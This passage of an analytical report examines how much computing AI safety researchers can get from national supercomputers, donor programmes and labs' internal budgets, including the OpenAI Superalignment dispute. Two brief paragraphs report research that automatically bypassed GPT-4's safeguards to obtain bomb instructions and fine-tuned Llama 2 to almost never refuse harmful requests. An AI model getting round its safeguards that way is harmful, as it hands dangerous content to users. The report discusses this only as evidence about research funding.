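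By the end of the year, Isambard-AI was running at more than 90 per cent of capacity, and some applicants had asked for ten times as much time as was available (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). Its operators deliberately leave a little capacity free to prevent long queues, so it was effectively full.

Olson also cites a May 2026 survey in which 87 per cent of users said they couldn't otherwise have done their work. Users of a free service have an obvious reason to call it essential, but their answer fits what academics report elsewhere, since most of them have no cloud budget. The market price of an H100 hardly matters to these researchers, who usually can't run their experiments if the machine is full.

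### Start-ups ask for more than the whole machine

The Sovereign AI Fund, a government-backed investor, gives its start-ups time on AIRR as well as money. In its first three months it received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can supply

*5,448 × 8,760 = 47.7 million GPU-hours a year*,

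so the start-ups asked for 1.4 times its yearly capacity. The average application was for about 335,000 hours, or 38 chips running for a year.

Some of that demand would disappear if the start-ups had to pay, because 67 million hours would cost $157 million at $2.35 an hour. Founders who can ask for free computing have little reason to ask for less than the most they could use, and they may also want the hours over several years. Still, these requests came just after the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen 38 per cent, and higher prices make free GPUs more attractive.

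The fund responded in June 2026 by doubling the AIRR time available to its start-ups. Olson reports that companies of all kinds get roughly a quarter of Isambard-AI's time and academics about three-quarters. That quarter is 11.9 million hours a year, which would meet less than a fifth of the start-ups' requests even if they got all of it.

On a full machine, extra hours for start-ups must come from other users. For example, if the start-ups' share rises from 10 to 20 per cent, everyone else's falls from 90 to 80 per cent, a loss of about 11 per cent of their time. It is unclear how much time the start-ups had before the increase, and Zenith's extra capacity may make up for the loss. But this is still crowding out by priority, because the start-ups got more hours through a government decision and not by outbidding universities.

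Under UKRI's rules, free computing can make up at most 70 per cent of the cost of a small company's industrial research project, so such a company that receives $40,000 worth of GPU time must spend at least $17,100 of its own money on the project. Academics don't have to match their awards.

Charging a fee would shorten the queue by discouraging inflated requests. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, told Olson that some socially valuable projects would then lose out. Safety research would be at risk, since it rarely produces anything to sell. DiRAC discourages waste without charging. Its users lose any hours left unused at the end of each quarter, and it reviews small projects that use less than half of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80 per cent.

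### How much computing does Britain want?

According to Salmon, the consultants Technopolis, in another report for the government, estimate national demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Dividing the current figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running nonstop, or about 700 to 840 Isambard-AIs.

This estimate seems too high for the computing that Britain has. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so four million of them would need up to 2.8 gigawatts, not counting cooling. The government wants six gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, more than three times what the country had in July 2025, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026). Britain therefore had less than two gigawatts at that time. British users can rent GPUs in other countries, and the estimate may include computing that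 people want but don't have.

Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of demand. That would be 5 billion of the 33 billion hours, more than 100 times what Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public machine, can supply, so the two figures can't both describe the same GPU-hours. The 15 per cent may reflect the answers to Technopolis's survey of compute users, which probably reached too many people who already use national machines.

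Forecasts of growth in demand are just as uncertain. Technopolis expects demand to grow roughly 30-fold in about five years, or to double every year. An earlier UK government forecast predicted 5.7-fold growth by 2035, or about 19 per cent a year. Planners who followed one forecast would build far too much or far too little if the other turned out to be right.

Neither number measures how many researchers go without computer time. A more useful question is whether Britain mainly lacks machines or people lack access to the machines that exist. A House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into this in November 2026 and will take written evidence until 15 January 2027.

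### Canada, Australia, Europe and the north of England

Canada publishes better evidence of a GPU shortage than Britain or the United States. Its national computing body holds an annual competition for time on public research computers. In 2025, the 702 projects that applied received 84 per cent of the CPU time they requested, but only 31 per cent of the GPU time (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

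Canada completed its reviews and still couldn't meet a third of the demand for GPUs. One of Zachariadis and colleagues' main conclusions, drawn from interviews with seven British organisations, is that slow manual review limits shared computing more than hardware does. That may be true of ordinary processors, but the Canadian figures suggest it isn't true of GPUs. The GPU shortage also began before the 2026 rise in rents, so that rise can't have caused it.

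Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that AI research is adding to the load on Australia's already overstretched supercomputers, and that academics have had to turn to private facilities that may not suit their work. Researchers who lose time on a free public machine and rent GPUs instead must pay market prices, from which free access had protected them.

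The European Union shares supercomputers among its members through a body called EuroHPC. It also runs AI Factories, centres that offer these machines and technical help to start-ups and small companies as well as researchers. Zachariadis and colleagues describe a EuroHPC platform that gives researchers one login and one allocation system for machines in several countries. This could help people find free capacity. In their simulations, however, sending every job wherever it would start soonest reduced the average delay but could overload the machine that received the jobs.

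Eight universities in northern England have shared a machine called Bede. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* reports that too many people want Bede's newer Grace Hopper chips, while its older V100s have time to spare. A researcher who trains probes on a small model could probably use the V100s today, but someone studying a recent large model needs the newer chips and has to wait. Counting every GPU on a national list therefore overstates how much computing is available to researchers who work on large language models.

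Bede also shows that researchers can lose access even when GPU prices don't change. Its funding ended in July 2026, and six of the eight universities agreed to pay for another year. Manchester's share rose from an eighth to a sixth, but users from outside the group lost their allocation.

### Who goes first, and does safety lose out?

| System | Who decides | Who has priority | Evidence of shortage |
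|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Reviewers, then a committee of computing centres | Projects in the six focus areas | More than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025 |
| AIRR Gateway | Public officials, partly by lottery | First-time users with top-tier proposals | Isambard-AI more than 90% busy |
| AIRR for start-ups | Sovereign AI Fund | Start-ups that the fund supports | Requests for 1.4 times Isambard-AI's yearly capacity |
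| Canada's competition | National computing body | Projects that win the annual competition | 31% of requested GPU time awarded |
| Bede | Member universities | Members, in equal shares | Too much demand for newer chips |

None of these systems reserves time for safety research, so its access depends on how well reviewers think it serves other goals. Gateway's staff ask whether a project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or other policy priorities. The strategy covers eight business sectors, and the missions include economic growth, the health service and clean energy, but neither list includes AI safety. An applicant who wants to find hidden flaws in language models has to argue that the work helps, for example, defence or the "digital and technologies" sector.

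That argument shouldn't be hard to make, since UKRI's examples of suitable research include algorithms that resist attack and algorithms that clearly explain their decisions. The criteria put safety research at a disadvantage mainly when it competes with a project that fits a mission perfectly, such as a model for detecting cancer.

American priorities are moving in a similar direction. Bruch reports that the new operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI, though interpretability, security and trust remain among NAIRR's goals. The Department of Energy opened a $293 million funding call for the same mission in March 2026 and gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. Allen and Taufer point out that such deadlines favour groups that already have partners and administrators. They also worry that universities will hire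 and build for the subjects that national programmes prioritise.

Most safety projects need so little computing that even a low priority might be enough. One per cent of the GPU time used on Isambard-AI is about 430,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for roughly 360 to 430 interpretability papers of the size mentioned above. If reviewers gave safety that share, most work on small models could go ahead. A study that runs a leading open-weight model for months is much easier to displace, because it needs as many hours as a start-up's project but doesn't produce a product.

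No published case appears to show a safety project losing its place to a start-up or a national mission. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the programmes don't publish refusals by subject. Zachariadis and colleagues asked British operators for anonymous job records and, where possible, the reasons for rejections, but couldn't get either on workable terms during their project. Without such records, nobody outside the programmes can tell whether reviewers reject safety proposals more often than others.

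Some safety researchers can't apply. A Gateway project leader must be under contract with an eligible organisation until after the project ends, and applicants must use an official work email address. NAIRR users must work through an eligible US-based organisation. A researcher who lives on a personal grant from a charity would probably need a university or nonprofit to take them on first, even if the computers had more GPUs.

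### What a fixed public budget buys

Like a university's own cluster, a national machine protects its users from higher prices until the government has to replace or expand it. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $300 million. If its chips are busy 90 per cent of the time for five years, that comes to about $1.40 per GPU-hour, excluding any electricity and staff costs not covered by that sum. Renting a similar chip on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so the government seems to have bought at a good time.

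The next machine will give fewer hours for the same money if chips cost more. When chips make up a share *s* of the total cost and their price rises by a factor *g*, a fixed budget buys

*1 / (1 − s + s × g)*

times as many. Suppose chips account for 70 per cent of the cost of a machine like Isambard-AI, and their price rises 40 per cent. The result is 0.78, so £225 million would buy about 4,260 chips instead of 5,448. The machine would lose 10.4 million GPU-hours a year, nearly as much as all companies now use on Isambard-AI.

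Britain's expansion plan is more sensitive to price, because it assumes computing will become much cheaper. The government promised an extra £1 billion to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. The first stage cost £250 million, so the expansion has to add 19 times as much computing with four times as much money, or 4.75 times as much computing per pound.

Better chips could deliver that. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a given area of silicon can do about 1.4 times as much calculation with each passing year, and at that rate a 4.75-fold improvement takes just over four and a half years. But the government gets the benefit only if chip makers keep the price of that silicon about the same. In a shortage they can charge more for the better chip and keep much of the gain. If the whole £1 billion went on hardware that cost 40 per cent more than planned, AIRR would grow to less than 15 times its original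 size.

The price increase affects a government sooner if it rents computing. NSF's $100 million for regional hubs would have bought 58.8 million H100-hours at the October 2025 price for a one-year contract, but only 42.6 million at the March 2026 price. The difference is about a third of the GPU-hours Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The actual loss would be smaller because the hubs will also spend money on things other than GPUs.

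## How far do donated and discounted compute fill the gap?

Donated compute can cover small-model research for the safety researchers who receive it, but most programmes accept few people. Donors announced much larger gifts in October and November 2026, while GPU prices were rising. Some of that compute is for other sciences, and one of the largest new machines will not open until mid-2027.

### Clusters built for safety research

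The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, lends researchers a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs and has a team that helps them use it. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists 16 professors among its users, at universities in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Germany and South Korea. Running nonstop, the cluster would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, worth $3.3 million at the $1.48 an hour that AWS charged for an A100 before October 2026. A trillion-weight model would take up 16 GPUs, a sixteenth of the cluster.

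In September 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was accepting new outside users on its compute cluster only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Two months later the application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to everyone, and CAIS does not appear to have announced a reopening since. CAIS had reserved most places for professors because of limited capacity, so a doctoral student without a well-connected supervisor would have had little chance of getting in even before the form closed.

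Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $1,443,540 over three years from March 2022 for Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a computing cluster, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios*. The cluster was to serve Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

That grant ran out in 2025. In May of that year, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 for the laboratory to buy compute over another three years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*. The new grant is 79 per cent larger and should last until 2028. But it went to the university, so it is unclear whether Hofvarpnir still runs a cluster.

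### The Alignment Project

Britain's AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) describes grants of up to £1 million per project and £5 million in AWS cloud credits, with Anthropic and AWS among the partners. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promises computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

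By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so fewer than 8 per cent succeeded. By comparison, NSF funded 19 per cent of its applications in 2025.

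The winners should have plenty of compute for small models. Split equally, the AWS credits come to about £83,000 (roughly $111,000) per project. That buys 18,600 H100-hours at AWS's October 2026 price of $5.97 for short reservations, which is enough to run 16 H100s for about seven weeks, or for at least 15 papers that use as much compute as the one on transcoders. Griffin adds that the projects include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Some may need no GPUs, which would leave more for the rest.

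The government planned a second round for summer 2026. In August AISI was offering successful applicants credits for company APIs as well as cloud computing. The API credits are useful mainly to evaluators.

### The large gifts of autumn 2026

Nvidia made the largest pledge aimed at safety research. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the company will provide computing worth $50 million a year for five years, mainly for research on the safety of AI agents. The recipients include an Oxford-led laboratory called BOLD, a project called SOFAIR at University College London, and Imperial College London.

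At Lambda's on-demand price of $3.99, $50 million a year would buy 12.5 million H100-hours, about a quarter of what Isambard-AI can supply and enough for about 10,000 papers of the kind described above. Small-model safety research in Britain could hardly use that much. But the pledge could let several groups run the largest open-weight models for months, which almost no academic can do now.

How much Nvidia's commitment helps researchers depends largely on how Nvidia carries it out. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported in mid-October that British cloud companies would supply the machines, but that Nvidia had not settled which companies or on what terms. If the companies value an hour of compute at $5.97 instead of $3.99, the researchers will get 8.4 million hours a year.

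Schmidt Sciences is paying for computing on a similar scale, though for every field of research. It gave $334 million to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois to buy and operate Garnet, a system that will use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. NCSA (2026) expects it to open in mid-2027 as part of the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which also includes Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago. Researchers around the world will be able to use the network, but the University of Illinois will have hours reserved for its staff. Safety researchers will have to compete for time with astronomers, biologists and climate scientists, as they do on national machines.

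AI labs are donating tokens more often than GPUs. The UK government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, but no cash. If the full £200 million went on tokens at list price and the labs' margin was 80 per cent, the computing would cost the companies about £40 million.

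### Fellowships and small credits

Some donated compute goes to individual researchers. Anthropic's safety fellowship gives each fellow roughly $60,000 of compute over four months, according to Granted, a website about research funding. That would rent five H100s from Lambda for the whole period, or buy 1.5 billion output tokens from Fable 5.2. Fellows also receive a weekly stipend.

Small cloud companies offer credits that are easier to get but run out quickly. CloudRift's *AI Grant* gives $100 to $1,000, mainly for consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. At $3.99 an hour, $1,000 would pay for about ten days on a single H100. That would be enough to train probes or try out steering vectors, but the experiments reported in most of the larger interpretability papers would cost more.

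The table shows how many H100s each of the main gifts could keep running nonstop. It uses Lambda's hourly price of $3.99 per H100 for cash and Nvidia's pledge, and AWS's $5.97 for the AWS credits.

| Gift | Roughly equal to | Who can use it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | 256 A100s | Safety researchers, mainly professors | Closed to new users in November 2025; no reopening announced |
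| Berkeley grant | 25 H100s for three years | One laboratory and Berkeley affiliates | Funded until 2028 |
| AWS credits for the Alignment Project | 127 H100s for one year | Researchers with a grant from the fund | Second round due in summer 2026 |
| Anthropic fellowship | 5 H100s for four months | Each fellow | 2026 intake advertised |
| Nvidia's British pledge | 1,430 H100s for five years | British universities and safety projects | Suppliers not settled in mid-October |

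Apart from Nvidia's pledge, the gifts in the table are small compared with the more than 800 H100 and H200 GPUs at Harvard's Kempner Institute, but they are still significant for research on small models.

### A gift of hours or a gift of money

NSF announced during the pilot of the American NAIRR programme that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had donated one million H100-hours and help from its technical staff. The donated hours are enough to run 114 H100s for a year, or about 8 per cent of what NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips could supply in that time. They are for research in science, engineering, health and other fields, so only some are likely to reach safety projects.

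The million hours would have cost $1.7 million at the October 2025 price for a one-year contract and $2.35 million at the March 2026 price. At Lambda's on-demand price in October 2026, they would cost $4 million.

A gift of a set number of compute hours protects a researcher from price increases, while a fixed sum of money buys fewer hours when prices rise. The table shows how price changes affected several gifts. Credits for Anthropic's API now buy more usage because Fable 5.2 is cheaper than Fable 5.1.

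| Gift | Change in price | Bought before | Buys after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100-hours | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour | 1 million hours | 1 million hours |
| $1.7 million in cash | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour | 1 million hours | 723,000 hours |
| £5 million in AWS credits, used in the US | $5.19 to $5.97 an hour | 1.28 million hours | 1.12 million hours |
| £5 million in AWS credits, used elsewhere | $4.72 to $5.97 an hour | 1.41 million hours | 1.12 million hours |
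| $10,000 in Anthropic credits | $50 to $40 per million tokens | 200 million tokens | 250 million tokens |

Researchers can spend cloud credits only with the provider that issues them, and that provider sets the prices. When AWS raised its rates for GPU reservations in October 2026, any unspent credits from its gift to the Alignment Project bought 13 to 21 per cent fewer GPU-hours on those reservations. AWS could therefore give the full £5 million it promised and still provide fewer hours than researchers expected.

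Donors who give GPU-hours bear the risk instead. A million H100-hours use at most 700,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs at most $70,000. If a paying customer is waiting for the same GPUs, the donor also gives up $2.35 million or more in rent. Cloud companies can therefore afford to donate the most when chips are plentiful, which is also when researchers can most easily pay for compute themselves.

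Cash has advantages too. The Berkeley laboratory can spend its grant on newer chips, storage or an engineer, whereas Voltage Park's gift will still be for H100s even when researchers want to study models that fit better on B300s. The laboratory can also avoid later price rises by buying chips early. At the 2024 price of about $32,500 per GPU for a four-H100 machine, the whole grant would buy about 80 H100s. If the laboratory rented year by year instead, its $863,000 a year would keep 58 H100s running at the October 2025 contract price, but only 42 at the March 2026 price.

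The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds science and AI safety, is encouraging researchers to own their machines because of the risks of renting. In its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closed on 31 October 2026, it warned that rental prices were rising and that access might become unreliable. It offered grants of about $30,000 to $100,000 for work such as designing small clusters that people can run themselves.

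The arithmetic supports Foresight if the buyer can keep the machines busy. Not counting running costs, $100,000 buys about three H100s at the 2024 price, and these can supply 26,280 GPU-hours a year for as long as they last. The same money rents about 25,000 GPU-hours in total at $3.99 an hour. But three H100s are far too few for a trillion-weight model.

### Did donors cut back during the shortage?

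There seems to be no public evidence that any donor cut or delayed a compute programme because of the 2026 price rise. CAIS closed applications in November 2025, before most of the rise in contract prices, and gave limited capacity as the reason for its restrictions.

Several donors increased their support. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, while one-year H100 contracts were getting more expensive. Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences all announced large gifts in the autumn. Nvidia also committed $1 billion to US science over five years, which it announced a week before its British pledge (Constantin, 2026).

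These announcements are a biased sample, because organisations publicise new gifts but seldom publicise decisions not to renew old ones. If a cloud company had halved its research credits in March 2026 without announcing it, the cut would not appear in any of these sources. The big projects also take a long time to plan, so the decision to build Garnet may date from before the shortage.

Scarcity can also make companies better able to donate compute. Chip makers and cloud companies earn more when compute is expensive, so they can more easily afford a gift of $50 million a year, even though each donated hour is worth more. A charity with a fixed budget gets no such benefit. If high prices last, companies that profit from AI may therefore provide a growing share of free compute.

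### Depending on the companies under study

That would worry researchers who study those companies' products. A group that needs OpenAI's credits next year may hesitate to publish something damaging about OpenAI this year, even if no contract forbids it. There seems to be no public example of a company cancelling credits over an unwelcome result, but researchers who avoid the subject would give a company no reason to cancel.

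Credits can also influence which questions researchers ask, because they usually work only with the donor's own products. A research group with free Claude tokens can test Claude more cheaply than a competitor's model, but it can't use the tokens for interpretability. If AI companies supply most of the free compute for safety, researchers will probably spend more time testing how closed models behave and less time studying what happens inside open ones.

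The British biosecurity laboratory could become especially dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. If they give the full £200 million, they will supply two-thirds of its announced resources by value. The government's £100 million could not replace their contribution if they withdrew, and no other seller could replace access to Claude or GPT.

Researchers and funders can reduce this dependence through the terms they agree. Published terms vary widely. CloudRift asks only to be mentioned when the researcher publishes. Foresight requires grantees to release their code, data and results openly, which guards against suppression of findings but could cause problems for researchers whose results would help attackers. It usually pays the whole grant at once, but for larger projects over several years it may pay in stages, provided grantees meet agreed milestones and report on them.

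Pooling money from many donors also makes it harder for a company to withhold support from research it dislikes. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million for the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. If AISI chooses what to fund and companies have no veto, a company can't stop funding one study without leaving the whole fund. The fund could still become wary of subjects that might drive away its larger contributors.

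Owning machines protects researchers better than receiving credits does. The universities in the Schmidt network own and operate their machines, so Schmidt Sciences can't switch them off over a disagreement. The universities will need money to replace the machines within a few years, but a researcher in the middle of a project won't lose access. A company can stop issuing credits much faster than a university can find another source of compute.

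Compute from a nonprofit has already supported research that embarrassed AI companies. Andy Zou and colleagues used the CAIS cluster to help find an automatic way to bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models, which then gave instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI could not have blocked the project by withdrawing GPU time, though no independent cluster could have given the group access to GPT-4's internals.

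### What safety researchers say they need

Nobody appears to have measured how much compute safety researchers want but can't get. An early survey asked alignment researchers how much more they could do with extra compute, to find out whether a shared cluster outside the universities would be worth building. Its organiser thought safety groups were wasting many hours managing small servers, and that university rules on hiring, pay and purchasing made this worse. The survey's results do not seem to be public.

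Some researchers doubted that a new cluster was the answer. Google's TPU Research Cloud was already lending out many of its AI chips, called TPUs, for free, but it did not cover the storage and ordinary machines that researchers needed to use the chips. By one user's account, many people could not pay a cloud bill of less than $500 a month, so they went without TPU time worth more than $50,000 a month. By paying those bills, a funder could have given them that time for less than 1 per cent of its value. The risk was that Google might end the programme, though its users would then have been no worse off than before it began.

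CAIS similarly justifies its cluster by arguing that large models are expensive and cumbersome to run, so many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety work. For a small group without an engineer, the technical help that comes with the GPUs may matter as much as the GPUs themselves. Foresight goes further and says that independent science and safety research "sorely lacks" secure infrastructure of its own.

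Both organisations have an interest in this view, since CAIS runs a compute cluster and Foresight has long promoted open technology. Foresight planned to open centres for AI researchers in San Francisco and Berlin in April 2026, according to a copy of its call for applications on the Longterm Wiki. Their statements show that people close to the field see compute as a real obstacle, but not how many projects it stops.

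One important study supported by the cluster needed very little compute. Researchers spent a few hundred dollars training Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused less than 1 per cent of harmful instructions, and their result came up in discussions in the US Congress. A 40 per cent rise in GPU prices would have added perhaps $100 or $200 to the cost.

The Alignment Project's rejections are better evidence of a shortage, though not specifically of compute. It left about 740 proposals unfunded, and most of those applicants probably needed salaries at least as much as GPUs. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, calls alignment one of the most "under‑resourced challenges of our time". Granted observes that most academic safety grants include little compute, so researchers who win funding elsewhere may still need a second donor to run a large experiment.

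## Do safety teams inside AI companies lose compute to paying customers?

Safety teams inside AI companies compete with customers for compute, but their main rivals are probably the teams building the next model. In the best-documented case, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured, but the team reportedly received far less. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute.

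### What a safety experiment costs a lab

A safety researcher at a frontier lab doesn't usually pay for GPU time. But the lab gives up the chance to sell those hours to customers or use them to train its next model. Economists call this an opportunity cost. Outside assessors add to this cost when a lab covers their computing.

The cost of giving a safety team an hour on a GPU depends on what the lab would otherwise have done. If the GPU would have served paying customers, the lab loses that revenue, which for Anthropic works out to about $11.90 per GPU-hour using Dylan Patel's top estimate of its revenue per megawatt. If the lab would instead have rented one less GPU, the cost is the rent. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5.27 an hour for each extra GPU, though the two figures may be for different chips.

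| The lab's situation | Cost per GPU-hour | Cost of a 10,000-hour experiment |
|---|---|---|
| It has idle GPUs | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| It can rent more GPUs to replace the ones in use | $5.27 | $52,700 |
| It has to turn customers away | $11.90 | $119,000 |

Higher revenue per GPU-hour directly raises the last of these costs, lost sales. If that revenue rose 3.33-fold, as in Dwarkesh Patel's scenario, the lab would lose about $396,000 in sales by running the experiment. The other two costs would stay the same unless rents also rose. A lab that can quickly rent more GPUs therefore has little reason to take them from safety researchers to serve customers, but in a shortage it may have no other way to serve those customers.

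Anthropic's session limits in spring 2026 suggest it was turning away some use at busy times, but its larger off-peak allowance suggests it had spare GPUs at other hours. Safety experiments that could wait until then would have cost it very little.

### How growth can make up for a smaller share

Revenue also helps safety teams, because it pays for more compute. Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPUs and safety researchers use 6,000 of them, or 6 per cent. If the lab triples its GPUs and keeps the share the same, safety gets 18,000. The share could fall by two-thirds, to 2 per cent, before safety had fewer GPUs than at the start. In general, if total compute grows by a factor *g*, a share *s* can fall to

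*s / g*

before the team loses any hours.

The growth in this example is realistic. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth in compute spending at about threefold a year. But when prices rise, spending grows faster than GPU-hours. If prices rose 40 per cent, four times as much money would buy only 2.9 times as many hours, and safety teams' share could fall from 6 per cent to 2.1 per cent before they got fewer hours than they started with.

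Anthropic can also pay for compute with investors' money. It raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That would cover about two years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

But safety teams need more compute each year if they study the lab's newest models and those models take more GPU-hours to run. If each experiment takes three times as many GPU-hours as before, the team needs 18,000 GPUs to run as many experiments as it used to run on 6,000. It then needs its full 6 per cent to keep up, and at 2 per cent it could run only a third as many experiments.

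### Customers or the next model?

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A safety team that needs more GPUs could therefore get them from capabilities research, the work of making models more able, without taking any from customers.

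Capabilities researchers have growing reasons to hold on to their GPUs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI tools speed up researchers, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a model in which

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*.

If AI tools double the effective amount of labour, one more GPU-hour produces 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much progress as before. The lab then gives up 46 per cent more progress for each hour it assigns to safety, even if no customer would have bought that hour.

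AI tools presumably speed up safety researchers as well as the researchers who improve the models, so both groups have more experiments to run and want more compute. Managers decide who gets it, and revenue still influences their decision because a better model will bring in more money later.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

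In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept its promise to give its safety team 20 per cent of its compute. About six people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though its total compute never came close to the promised share. OODA Loop relays a similar account from someone on the team, who said that OpenAI often refused even a fraction of the promised compute, which stopped the team from doing its work. That person may also have been one of Fortune's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

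Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He said publicly that the team had been short of compute and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Sutskever resigned too, and Quartz reports that OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into the four-year pledge.

OpenAI described the pledge more broadly in a 2024 letter, saying it had committed at least 20 per cent of its secured computing resources to AI safety and denying that it had promised them to the Superalignment team. By that description, compute for other safety work at OpenAI would also count. Fortune's sources described only one team's budget, so their account doesn't show whether OpenAI was keeping the broader pledge.

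The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and did not grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 8 per cent of the total by May 2024 and less than 1 per cent by July 2026. The pledge also ran over four years, so OpenAI could delay providing much of the compute.

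A more exact figure appeared in 2026, when a New Yorker investigation found that the team had received only 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That is well below even the 8 per cent in the calculation above.

It is less clear that customers got the GPUs instead. Fortune mentions accusations that OpenAI was putting product launches ahead of safety, but these don't show where the GPUs went. Rising market prices can't explain the refusals either, because H100 rental prices were falling at the time. The team seems to have lost out because OpenAI's leaders gave other work priority.

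Tech Brew reports that OpenAI has since closed most of its safety teams. If their members continued their safety research on other teams, it would now be harder to tell which GPU-hours count towards the pledge.

### Six per cent at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI itself used about 12 per cent.

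If research takes two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute, safety gets about 4 per cent of the total. That share of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion would be about $400 million in three months, compared with $50 million a year from Nvidia's pledge to British safety research. The estimate for Anthropic is rough, because one week in July may not be typical of the quarter, but the gap is so large that safety researchers inside Anthropic almost certainly have far more compute than those outside it.

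A share of 6 per cent doesn't show whether those researchers have enough compute, because some safety work needs few GPUs. The best evidence of a shortage at OpenAI was the refused requests. Data from a single week also can't show whether the share is rising or falling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but those efforts include advocating regulation, which takes people's time and hardly any compute.

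Safety's share of compute also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean (2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*) would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*) would also rather overcount capabilities work than undercount it, because companies might relabel their work to avoid limits. A lab that counted all mixed projects as safety would report a higher safety share for the same experiments.

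Larsen and Dean illustrate their categories with a hypothetical disclosure from a lab that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 4 per cent for other research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for classifiers that check for misuse. If the lab counted the classifiers as safety, its safety share would double from 4 to 8 per cent. The compute used by the classifiers would probably also grow with sales, since more customers would mean more activity to check.

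Outsiders could check a promise about compute more easily than many other safety promises. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Larsen and Dean propose that labs log the GPU-hours of every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measurements like its own. It has also discussed reserving compute for safety, though EconoTimes describes this as one possible measure, not a commitment.

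In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September to focus "the relevant resources" on another goal that it thought would do more for safety. It did not name compute as the reason, and the resources could have been staff, compute or both. By Anthropic's account, they went to other safety-related work rather than to customers.

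### Did the training delay move compute to safety?

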